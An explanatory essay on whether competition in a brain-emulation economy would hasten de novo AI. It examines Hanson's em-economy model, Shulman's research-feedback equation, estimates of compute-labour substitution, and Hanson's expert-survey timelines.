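# Competition in a brain-emulation economy and the race to build de novo AI

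## What is an emulation economy, and why might de novo AI follow it?

A brain emulation, or em, is software that copies a particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. De novo AI is general artificial intelligence that people design or train without copying any particular brain; today's large language models are steps toward it. Most writing about advanced AI assumes that de novo AI will come first. A smaller body of work, most of it by or in reply to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, supposes that emulations will come first. They would be cheaper than human workers and come to do most of the world's work, creating an emulation economy.

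An emulation economy would still contain firms, governments and research laboratories, staffed by minds that can run much faster than ours. Some of them would want to build de novo AI, and others would have reason to fear it. The dispute is over whether competition among them would bring de novo AI sooner, and whether it would reward careful or hasty developers.

### What an emulation needs

In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) lists three requirements for emulating a brain: a great deal of fast parallel computing, a way to scan a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, and a good enough model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. With all three, engineers can model every cell in the scan and connect the models as the cells are connected in the original brain. The result should respond as the original would,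 so you can talk to it, and it may do a job for you if you give it enough reason.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both match a brain's outputs, but only an emulation has to do so through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. Hanson's economy needs emulations in this strict sense, because an employer pays for what a person can do in situations that nobody wrote down.

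Researchers first record neurons as they fire in a living brain. After death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, image each one, and trace every neuron and synapse (the junction between two neurons) through the stack. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and adjust the parameters until the model's activity matches the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues think complete recordings of a human brain at single-neuron resolution will never be possible. Modellers would instead have to infer how a human neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry, using rules worked out on small animals.

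### How far off it is in 2026

The best results come from flies and fish. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced the first complete wiring map of an adult male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* also describes a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same larval zebrafish, the kind of paired data modellers most lack.

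Claims about brain emulation have sometimes gone beyond the evidence. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a fly-brain model driving a virtual body, and its chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, objected that such viral posts bypass scientific rigour, and called for agreed definitions and tests. The objection looks right. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons lists the minimum ingredients for an emulation: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model of any animal has all of them.

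The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. When the team released it, reviewers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Simulations have reached the scale of a human brain, but they don't reproduce any particular person's brain. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, which also run most AI), with wiring extrapolated from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The simulation covered about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of real speed. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, around the low end of estimates for a human brain. Bigger computers will not supply the missing measurements, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the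 main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Stanford researchers now plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about its usefulness and feasibility.

Schons optimistically guesses that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but he would not be surprised if it took 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to pool data from many brains. This is a problem for Hanson's scenario, which depends on copying particular people who are already good at their jobs.

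The cost of running an emulation is uncertain because nobody knows how much biological detail it needs. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. Schons, assuming very simple neurons, estimates about 10^19 operations per second, one to three petabytes of memory and about 20,000 GPUs. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, the emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, or 400 times the pay of a professional who earns $100 an hour. This price calculation is not from Schons.

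That estimate could be too low, because both of Zanichelli and colleagues' hardware scenarios omit long-term changes in synapses. The resulting mind could not form new memories, which would seriously limit its usefulness as a worker. The estimate could also be too high, because software that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives might cut the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude. Hardware also improves. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a threefold gain in peak processing speed every two years, but only a 1.6-fold gain in memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data. If chip prices stayed the same, closing a 400-fold gap would take about 11 years at the first rate and 25 at the second (again a calculation from their figures, not their forecast). The slower rate is probably the better guide, because these simulations spend much of their time moving data.

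De novo AI is far ahead of brain emulation, so the emulation economy is a scenario for what might follow if de novo AI stalled, or governments held it back, long enough for emulation to overtake it.

### From copying to subsistence wages

Hanson takes emulations (ems) as given and applies ordinary supply and demand. He assumes light regulation and strong competition as a reference point, without predicting that no government will interfere. He also considers only an early period in which an em's owner can run it or leave it switched off, but cannot, for example, merge two ems or extract the part of one that is good at music.

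Each human worker takes two decades to raise and educate. With ems, this has to be done only once, and every further copy needs only a computer to run on. Suppose, for illustration, that running an em costs $1 an hour and that a good engineer earns $100. Whoever controls an engineer's em makes $99 for each hour an extra copy works, so they make more copies. The controllers of other good engineers' ems do the same. The copies compete for the same work, which pushes pay down until an hour of engineering sells for about $1 and further copying is no longer profitable.

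That floor is the subsistence wage, which just covers an em's hardware, energy and bandwidth. Human wages drop to the same level, since no employer will pay a person more than the rent on an equivalent machine. Humans who own land or shares could still do very well because their holdings would grow with the economy, but those who own nothing would have no way to earn a living. Hanson calls the fall in wages a very robust prediction and says only draconian global intervention could prevent it.

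This argument is mostly convincing given its assumptions, but it also requires the controllers of good ems to compete. If a single owner held all the best engineers, they could ration copies and keep the price up. Hanson expects firms to scan the smartest and most conscientious people, and most ems to descend from the best few hundred humans. A few hundred sellers of close substitutes would struggle to hold a cartel together, since any one could take the whole market by undercutting the rest. However, a world government could impose a cartel.

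### Why output would grow so fast

Factories today can make machines quickly, but the number of workers grows slowly, so adding more machines brings diminishing returns. In Hanson's example, a worker with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than a worker with 500. In an emulation economy, factories can also make substitutes for workers. Doubling both the machines and the workers doubles output, so growth is limited by how fast industry can build more hardware.

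Textbook growth arithmetic shows how strong this claim is. If the stock of machines and ems adds a fraction *r* of its own value each month, after wear and tear, it doubles every ln 2 / *r* months, or about 0.69 / *r*. Doubling every 15 years, Hanson's figure for the present economy, requires growth of about 4.6% a year. Doubling every month requires 69% a month. Every dollar's worth of chip plants, power stations and computers would have to yield new ones at a rate of 69 cents' worth a month. A chip plant now takes years to build. Fast-thinking engineers could shorten that by a lot, but concrete would still need time to set. The assumption that plants could be built fast enough seems the weakest part of the argument.

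Hanson also argues for the same conclusion from history. According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that the human economy has passed through distinct growth modes, each with its own doubling time, the time it takes the economy to double in size.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times faster |
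| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times faster |
| Next mode, if the jump is of similar size | about two weeks | about 140 to 250 times faster |

The 6.3-year doubling time is for the industrial mode alone. In Hanson's model, the world economy is still a mixture of farming and industry, so it grows more slowly. In his talk, Hanson describes the next mode less precisely, with the economy doubling every month, every week, or even faster. Two past jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third, and the table's figures don't depend on which technology comes next. The table does show that the growth rate has changed more than a hundredfold before.

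### How long the emulation era would last

In an interview with Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that the emulation era, the calendar period in which ems dominate the economy, "may only last a year or two". A rough calculation makes this more plausible. Foraging lasted some two million years and farming about ten thousand, and the economy doubled roughly ten times in each era. If the economy doubled every month in an emulation era, it would double ten times in under a year, and after two years it would be about 17 million times its starting size.

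Hanson estimates a typical em's speed-up at 1,000, meaning that it would think 1,000 times faster than a biological human. It would experience two calendar years as 2,000 subjective years. A full career, which Hanson puts at perhaps a subjective century, would take about five calendar weeks. An economy that doubled every month would double every 83 subjective years, so a typical em would find growth slower than we do now, even though it would look explosive to a human.

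The speed-up depends on Hanson's assumption that running an em twice as fast costs twice as much, up to speeds of perhaps ten million times human, so that an hour of thought costs the same at any speed. Present machines are far too slow. The Fudan simulation would have to run about 120,000 times faster to reach 1,000 times human speed. Money alone would not close the gap, because signals inside a computer cannot travel faster than light. Brain simulations typically update every neuron each 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At 1,000 times human speed, that leaves a ten-millionth of a second for each update, in which light travels 30 metres. Signals between distant neurons take milliseconds to arrive in a real brain, which gives designers some slack, but a fast em would still need hardware far more compact than a hall full of GPUs. If ems could run only 10 times faster than humans, they would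 experience only 20 years in the same two calendar years.

### Two waves of change

Hanson told Klein that something else may happen when the emulation era ends, "I know not what". Bostrom's candidate is de novo superintelligence. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, he points out that the order of arrival matters because mature AI would outdo emulations, but not the reverse. If de novo AI comes first, it takes the jobs that emulations might have done, and their later arrival changes little. If emulations come first, the world goes through one upheaval when they arrive and still faces a second transition, from a world run by emulations to one with de novo superintelligence.

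Judging by the hardware figures, de novo AI should win in the end because it needs much less computation. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations per second are enough to replicate brain-like competence. That is a ten-thousandth of what Schons thinks an emulation needs, and about the peak output of a single recent AI chip. On those numbers, a mind of human ability could run for about $2 an hour, compared with $40,000 for an emulation. Carlsmith's number is very uncertain, and engineers could narrow the gap by stripping biological detail out of emulations, but the more they strip out, the closer they come to building de novo AI. Owners who don't understand how an emulation works also have few ways to improve it beyond running it faster or copying it, whereas a designer can rework any part of a de novo system.

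*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's discussion, gives reasons to expect the second transition, from ems to AI, to be gentler than a direct leap from humans to AI. Ems would already be numerous and fast, so new AI would stand out less, and the control problem (getting an AI to do what its makers intend) is probably easier when the overseers think nearly as well as the AI. But the world would have to survive two transitions when one might have been enough. Bostrom thinks emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, though he leaves it unclear whether the two together are safer than one. He also warns that partial knowledge of the brain could let engineers build brain-inspired AI before anyone builds an em, in which case there would be no emulation era.

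Bostrom's argument doesn't establish how soon the second wave would come. Hanson expected de novo AI to take a long time even with ems working on it, but very slow research could still finish within 2,000 lived years.

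## How much faster could emulated researchers build de novo AI?

In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated in a series of blog posts how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments. Hanson thought that even a very rich emulation economy would find it hard to improve on the design of the human mind. Carl Shulman, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, challenged this. He imagined an em that could study the relevant work for 100 years in eight hours, then split into a million copies, each thinking 1,000 times faster than a human. He asked whether the copies would really be unable to build a superhuman AI within a month.

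In that month the copies would do about 83 million researcher-years of work. Hanson didn't directly address how much faster ems could build de novo AI, because his scenario assumed no machine intelligence apart from ems. The speedup depends on how much of AI research is thinking and how much is waiting for something to finish.

### Where the extra speed would come from

Running emulations faster shortens any work that consists of thought. Fitting a century of study into Shulman's eight hours would require a speed-up of about 110,000, far above the 1,000 that Hanson considers typical. At the higher speed, light would travel 27 centimetres between updates of the simulated neurons, so the computer would have to be tiny. Hanson's speed would change the timeline little, since the century of study would take five weeks and Shulman's month would become a little over two months.

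A million copies help only if they can divide the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory where no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Ems would be easier to organise than human recruits, since one em can learn the project before it is copied. But Hanson's early ems cannot merge, so copies can share what they learn afterwards only by talking or writing.

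A project could also staff itself with copies of its best people. Shulman asked how many people like the mathematician John von Neumann had ever worked on AI. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's top employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, though this rests on only eight guesses. But Trammell warns that copies of one AI share its biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. The same should be true of ems from one clan, at least until years of different experience make them think differently. A laboratory would probably do better with copies of fifty good people than with copies of one.

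Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Shulman, adds some smaller gains. An em can save a copy of itself at its most productive and restart from there. Researchers can try variations in an em's brain or education and immediately copy any that work to all their hardware.

Finally, researchers could experiment on the ems themselves. Shulman expected this to show precisely how human minds work and so to guide the design of an AI. Neuroscientists cannot record every neuron in a living human brain or run the same brain twice from the same starting point. With an em they could do both, so they could pause it, change one connection, run it again on identical input and compare every signal. This should make it much easier to find out which details of the brain matter for intelligence.

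It is hard to judge how much this would help them. Engineers can already read every number inside a large language model, and they still cannot explain most of what it does. But they may not need a full explanation, because an engineer who can delete parts of a mind and check whether it still works could make a lot of progress without one.

### Shulman's growth equation

Shulman set out the feedback more formally in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a guest post in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection. Let *s* be the stock of research, counted in researcher-years already spent on improving emulation design. Let *h* be the hardware the project has, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

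ds/dt = *h* · *e*(*s*)

The project has *h* · *e* researchers, and each adds one researcher-year of work per year. As the research accumulates, each em needs less computing power, so *e* rises and the same hardware can run more researchers.

Shulman left the function *e*(*s*) open. A simple way to explore it, which is not in the post, is to make *e* proportional to *s* to the power *p*, so that doubling the stock of research multiplies the researchers per unit of hardware by 2^*p*. Write *s*₀ for the starting stock and *g* for its starting growth rate, which is the number of researchers divided by *s*₀. The solutions are:

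- *p* below 1: *s* = *s*₀ [1 + (1 − *p*)*gt*]^(1/(1 − *p*))
- *p* equal to 1: *s* = *s*₀ exp(*gt*)
- *p* above 1: *s* = *s*₀ [1 − (*p* − 1)*gt*]^(−1/(*p* − 1)), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1/((*p* − 1)*g*)

For a project that has accumulated 100,000 researcher-years of work and runs 100,000 emulated researchers at human speed, *g* is 1 per year, and the stock of research doubles as follows.

| *p* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Later |
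|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months | each takes 1.4 times as long as the last |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | steady |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | infinite after 12 months |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so *p* has to fall at some point. Hanson expected engineers to cut the cost of ems by several orders of magnitude quite easily and then find few further savings, so *p* would start high and later fall to near zero. For AI software, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* guesses that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains remain after AI takes over AI research.

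In this equation, where *e* is proportional to a power of *s*, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner, but a project growing by steady doublings continues to do so. Whether growth speeds up or fades depends only on *p*. Shulman wrote instead that such a project would explode immediately if it got ten times the hardware.

Hanson replied that the argument rested on a basic economic confusion. Cheap ems would make their owner rich, he said, but anyone else with money could invest in research too. Shulman answered that a firm that alone knew how to make cheap ems would get far more research for its money than its rivals. They were disputing which firm would get ahead, not how fast research as a whole would go.

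Economists now try to measure *p* for AI software, which they call "returns to research effort". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the same division between growth that fizzles out, stays at a constant rate or keeps accelerating. The best-known estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which compares the number of research papers with the rate of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges reach as low as 0.4 and as high as 3.2. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the average of the central estimates and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would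 become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation.

These figures don't apply directly to an emulation economy, because Shulman's equation is about research on emulation design. A better em design makes the next emulated researcher cheaper, but a half-built de novo AI doesn't do this until it can do some of the research. Before then, *e* doesn't depend on the stock of AI research, so *p* is zero in the equation and the stock grows linearly on fixed hardware. The runaway growth that Shulman described would begin only once the AI could help build its successor.

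The straight line is probably too pessimistic. Unfinished AI can be useful, and Chan and colleagues note that AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. Work on ems would also advance AI. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make ems several orders of magnitude cheaper without understanding them well enough to write a de novo AI. If he was right, firms that only want cheaper workers would also do much of the AI research.

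### A 50-year project at em speed

Suppose de novo AI is 500,000 researcher-years away, so that 10,000 people would need 50 years to build it. (These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.) A million ems at 1,000 times human speed do a billion researcher-years of work each year. If they can do all of it in parallel, they finish in 4.4 hours, or half a subjective year for each em. If instead every idea depends on the one before, extra copies don't help, and the thousandfold speed-up alone cuts the 50 years to 18 days.

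If an hour of em work costs $1, as in the earlier wage example, the whole project would cost about $4.4 billion. The million ems would need as much hardware as a billion ems at human speed, so nobody could do this in the first weeks of an emulation economy. But a thousand ems at the same speed could still finish the parallel version in six months. And if the estimate of 500,000 were 100 times too low, the million ems would still need only 18 days, instead of 4.4 hours.

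Time spent waiting matters far more. Some of the 50 years would go on training runs, chip manufacture and physical tests, which thinking faster would not shorten.

| What the 50 years consist of | Time with a million ems at 1,000 times speed |
|---|---|
| Thinking that divides freely | 4.4 hours |
| Thinking that has to happen in order | 18 days |
| 1% waiting, the rest thinking | about 6 months |
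| 10% waiting, the rest thinking | about 5 years |

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, makes the same point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction *f* of the work goes *S* times faster, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*S*) times faster. With *f* at 0.9, the overall speedup can't exceed 10, however large *S* is. The project could meet Shulman's one-month deadline only if waiting took up no more than 1/600 of the original project, and could finish within a two-year emulation era only if waiting took up no more than 4%.

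A tenth may be realistic, but the fraction could also be smaller. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs today at three months or more. Five years of waiting is 20 three-month runs in a row, each of which has to finish before the developers can plan the next. Twenty generations of AI between the arrival of ems and the arrival of de novo AI doesn't seem absurd, but neither does five, which would take 15 months. For an em at 1,000 times human speed, a single three-month run would last 250 subjective years.

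Fast growth in hardware would remove some of this waiting but not all of it. If the five years are the time the laboratory's starting machines would need to work through a list of experiments, then doubling its hardware every month would let it finish the list in about five and a half months. But the five years might instead be 20 training runs of three months each, done in sequence. More machines let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but, as Trammell explains, only technical advances such as faster chips shorten a chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the last. A laboratory with a thousand times the hardware could start a thousand runs at once, but it would still wait three months for the first result.

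But a world with fast ems might also have faster chips. Salamon points out that ems would speed up as computers did. If ems reached 1,000 times human speed because chips had become 1,000 times faster at each step of a computation, a three-month training run would take about two hours, though it would still feel like three months to the em in charge of it. If ems reached that speed mainly because engineers spread each brain over more processors, training runs would stay slow. The brain is highly parallel and its parts are slow, so some of the speed-up would probably come from using more processors. Chan and colleagues mention two other ways around long runs: developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient training reaches the same ability sooner. Nobody knows how far either would go, and neither these methods nor faster chips would speed up chemistry or construction.

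### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

In the example, waiting is a fixed share of the project, but researchers with plenty of time to think would try to reduce it. They could choose their experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early, or learn from small models what they now learn from large ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily research labour can replace computing. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for fixed computing. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the speed of progress has a ceiling however many researchers there are. If σ is 0, they are needed in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers.

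Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made an early attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If companies responded by buying a lot more computing per employee, the two should be good substitutes. On this basis, they estimated σ at 2.58. But AI models also grew enormously, and a company may need experiments close in size to its largest model. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, and the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

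Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption most weakens the near-frontier estimate, because it holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The higher estimate is also fragile, dropping to 1.49 if the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 with a different method of pricing computing. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but 0.89 indicates complements rather than substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

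The research group Epoch AI took a σ of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing and concluded that any explosion driven by software alone would soon stall. Forethought argues that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. The manufacturing studies cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while automated research would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Finally, better algorithms let experiments run with less compute, so the same hardware can run more of them.

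Its best argument is that progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing and developers could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, so this counts heavily against a σ of zero. Forethought guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute 100,000 times in under a year.

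Part of Forethought's case is weaker for ems than for AI. Ems of the best researchers would be no smarter than those researchers, so the gain from smarter workers would be limited to about the sixfold gain reported in the survey. The ems' speed should still help, because they could reorganise a laboratory around scarce computing in days.

The 50-year example shows how much the speed-up depends on σ. Going from 10,000 people to a million ems at 1,000 times human speed multiplies research labour by 100,000. If we hold computing fixed and give labour and computing equal weight, as Forethought does, the pace of research is (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *L* is labour and *K* is computing, both starting at 1, and ρ is 1 − 1/σ. The last two columns apply this formula to the example and are not forecasts by the sources named.

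| Source of σ | σ | Research goes faster by | 50 years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw computing | 2.58 | 32,000 times | 14 hours |
| Forethought, upper end | 1 | 316 times | 58 days |
| Whitfill and Wu, other computing prices | 0.89 | 50 times | 1 year |
| Forethought, lower end | 0.83 | 20 times | 2.5 years |
| American manufacturing | 0.7 | 5 times | 10 years |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | about 0 | not at all | 50 years |

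The weights matter as well as σ. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing. With σ at 1, that share gives labour a weight of a third, and the 50 years become 13 months instead of 58 days. It also cuts their estimates of the returns to research effort by a factor of three, to below 1, so software progress on fixed hardware would slow down instead of accelerating. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who thought ten times the computing would make the programme perhaps five times faster. That would give computing a weight of about 0.7, close to Ho and Whitfill's two thirds.

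Research in 2026 has not settled the matter. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves experimental computing to future work. Ho and Whitfill want direct tests, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each group discovers.

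Ems would also change the balance between labour and experiments, because they run on hardware that a laboratory could otherwise use for experiments. On Schons's figures, one em at human speed occupies about 20,000 GPUs. A laboratory that split its hardware in today's proportions, one third for researchers and two thirds for experiments, would have 40,000 GPUs of experimental computing for every em. While ems needed that much hardware, researchers would be scarcer than experiments. Researchers would be left waiting for machines, as Shulman describes, only once ems needed much less hardware.

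The estimates of σ also matter less if hardware grows as fast as Hanson expects. In the worst case, σ is 0 and progress is strictly proportional to the number of experiments. Even then, if hardware doubled every month, a 50-year programme would take about nine months, by which time the laboratory could run about 400 times as many experiments as at the start. If hardware doubled every year, the programme would take about five years. Hardware growth would not help if developers enlarged the AI they were trying to build as fast as they added machines, because each experiment would use up the extra capacity. But if the AI stayed a fixed size, say one that needs about as much computing as Carlsmith's estimate for a brain, the laboratory could run more experiments on it every month.

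## Why did Hanson expect de novo AI to take long even with emulations at work?

Hanson thought far more than 50 years of work remained. In 2012 he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away at the pace of progress then, and possibly a great many centuries. He told interviewers much the same in 2019. Shulman's one-month challenge is strongest if building AI is a problem that enough clever thinking would solve, but Hanson doubts that there is any single problem to solve.

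### Many tools and small improvements

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. Organisms and industries improve through many small changes, and he expects intelligence to be similar, although academics like to reduce a subject to a few simple principles. He doubts that researchers could reproduce everything an insect does, even with as much computing power as an insect's brain has, because insects cope with so many small, messy problems. If he is right, even a brilliant em would have to find the tools a few at a time.

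Hanson's evidence comes from the history of innovation. He calls progress lumpy when a few big advances account for most of it, and he thinks it rarely is. The most cited research papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is about the same in every field. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on, and the biggest jumps made up little of the total improvement. Hanson grants that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, was a lump, but says computing had produced similar lumps over 70 years. The citation evidence seems weak for derivative and landmark papers alike, since citations record credit and are a poor measure of how much a discovery lets a machine do.

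The chance of reaching human-level AI early depends on how lumpy progress is. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If human-level AI depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or about 10% over the first 20 years. If it depends on thousands of small steps, it will take about 180 to 220 years, and the chance in the first 20 years is close to zero.

Hanson also expects ems to keep many of their jobs after other software becomes very capable. In his Overcoming Bias post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he argues that an old technology survives competition from a completely new one when the new one's advantage varies a lot between uses, relative to its average advantage. Asphalt carries far more traffic than gravel, for example, but people still walk despite having cars. Mental work is extremely varied. Ordinary software might still displace human workers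 quickly, because chips keep improving and brains don't, but ems would run on chips too. Hanson therefore expects ems to take back many jobs that humans had lost to computers, and then to lose ground slowly. He adds that brain software is unusually well integrated, while engineers build programs from separate modules, which is quicker but makes them rot sooner.

All this assumes that no single team invents a general AI that beats everything else at most mental tasks. Hanson calls that scenario "crazy", though not impossible. In his 2016 book on the emulation economy, *The Age of Em*, he gave his analysis at least a 5% chance of being useful. He raised this to 80% in the later post.

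The argument about hardware has a gap. By Schons's and Carlsmith's figures, an em needs 10,000 times as much computing power as a de novo AI, so an AI that had to think 1,000 times as long as an em to finish a job would still do it for a tenth of the price.

### Hanson's survey

Hanson worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993. He writes in *AI Progress Estimate* that when he presented a paper at a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he guessed the field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years. A few other veterans there roughly agreed. Until 2017 he kept asking experts he met at talks, workshops and private events for similar estimates. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it 20 years earlier, so that nobody could pick out the successes with hindsight.

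AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, later updated) lists the answers. The table shows some of them, with the years left if progress continued at the same average pace. For example, at 5% in 20 years, all of the progress would take 400 years, of which 380 remain.

| Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | already past human level | none |
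| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | less than 1% | over 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | less than 0.5% | over 3,980 |

In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), AI Impacts calculates a median of 372 years from 2020, which is what Mitchell's 2012 answer gives after subtracting the eight years in between. The figure looks far more precise than about 15 casual conversations can justify.

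The extrapolation also assumes a constant pace. Four of the nine people who commented on the pace said it was increasing, three said it was steady and two said it was slowing. All four who saw an increase answered in 2014 or later, after neural networks had begun to do well, and three of them dated it to the last few years. This matters a great deal. If a subfield had covered 5% of the distance in 20 years and its pace then doubled every 20 years, it would need about 68 more years instead of 380. (That calculation is not from Hanson or AI Impacts.)

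### From centuries to months

Hanson's estimate that de novo AI is "centuries away" assumes current rates of progress, in an economy that doubles about every 15 years, so it doesn't imply that ems would go centuries without such AI. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he measures time in economic doublings for his forecast about ems. AI progress can be measured the same way, though the following conversion is not his.

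At 15 years per doubling, 200 years is about 13 doublings and 400 years is about 27. If AI progress keeps pace with the economy, and the economy doubles every month, de novo AI arrives 13 to 27 months after the emulation economy starts. Hanson expects the emulation era to last a year or two, so even on his pessimistic view of AI research, de novo AI could arrive around the end of that era, or perhaps before. If the economy doubled every week, the wait would be three to six months.

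For ems running at 1,000 times human speed, a wait of 13 to 27 months would last about 1,100 to 2,200 subjective years. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, noted in his review *The Age of Em* (2016) that Hanson's scenario requires many subjective centuries to pass before anyone builds AI from scratch, which could still happen within two or three calendar years.

It is already cautious to assume that ems would only keep AI progress in pace with the economy. A researcher today lives through 15 years while the economy doubles, but an em would live through 83. On this assumption, AI would advance less than a fifth as much per year of an em's life as it does per year of a human researcher's life now. Hanson might accept this because he thinks innovation comes from experience of trying things out across the whole economy, and only partly from researchers thinking. AI research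 also has to wait for experiments, which supports the same view.

### Why AI might fall behind the economy

Hanson expected AI to progress more slowly than the economy grew. McCluskey reports two reasons in *AGI Timelines* (2016), a second post on the book. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work.

One reason is that Hanson expects hardware to improve more slowly. He thinks better hardware makes better algorithms possible, because algorithms have become more efficient at close to the rate at which hardware costs have fallen. McCluskey points out that the only paper Hanson cites for this compares the two rates without showing that one causes the other. Some third factor could drive both. McCluskey gives Hanson's explanation less than a 50% chance of being right, which seems fair on that evidence.

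The other reason is that an emulation economy would depend less on innovation, since it could double just by adding machines and copies of workers. Today's growth relies more on new ideas, so each doubling brings more of them. If each doubling in the emulation economy brought only half as much AI progress, the wait for de novo AI would lengthen to between 27 and 53 months, and even a two-year emulation era would end before it arrived.

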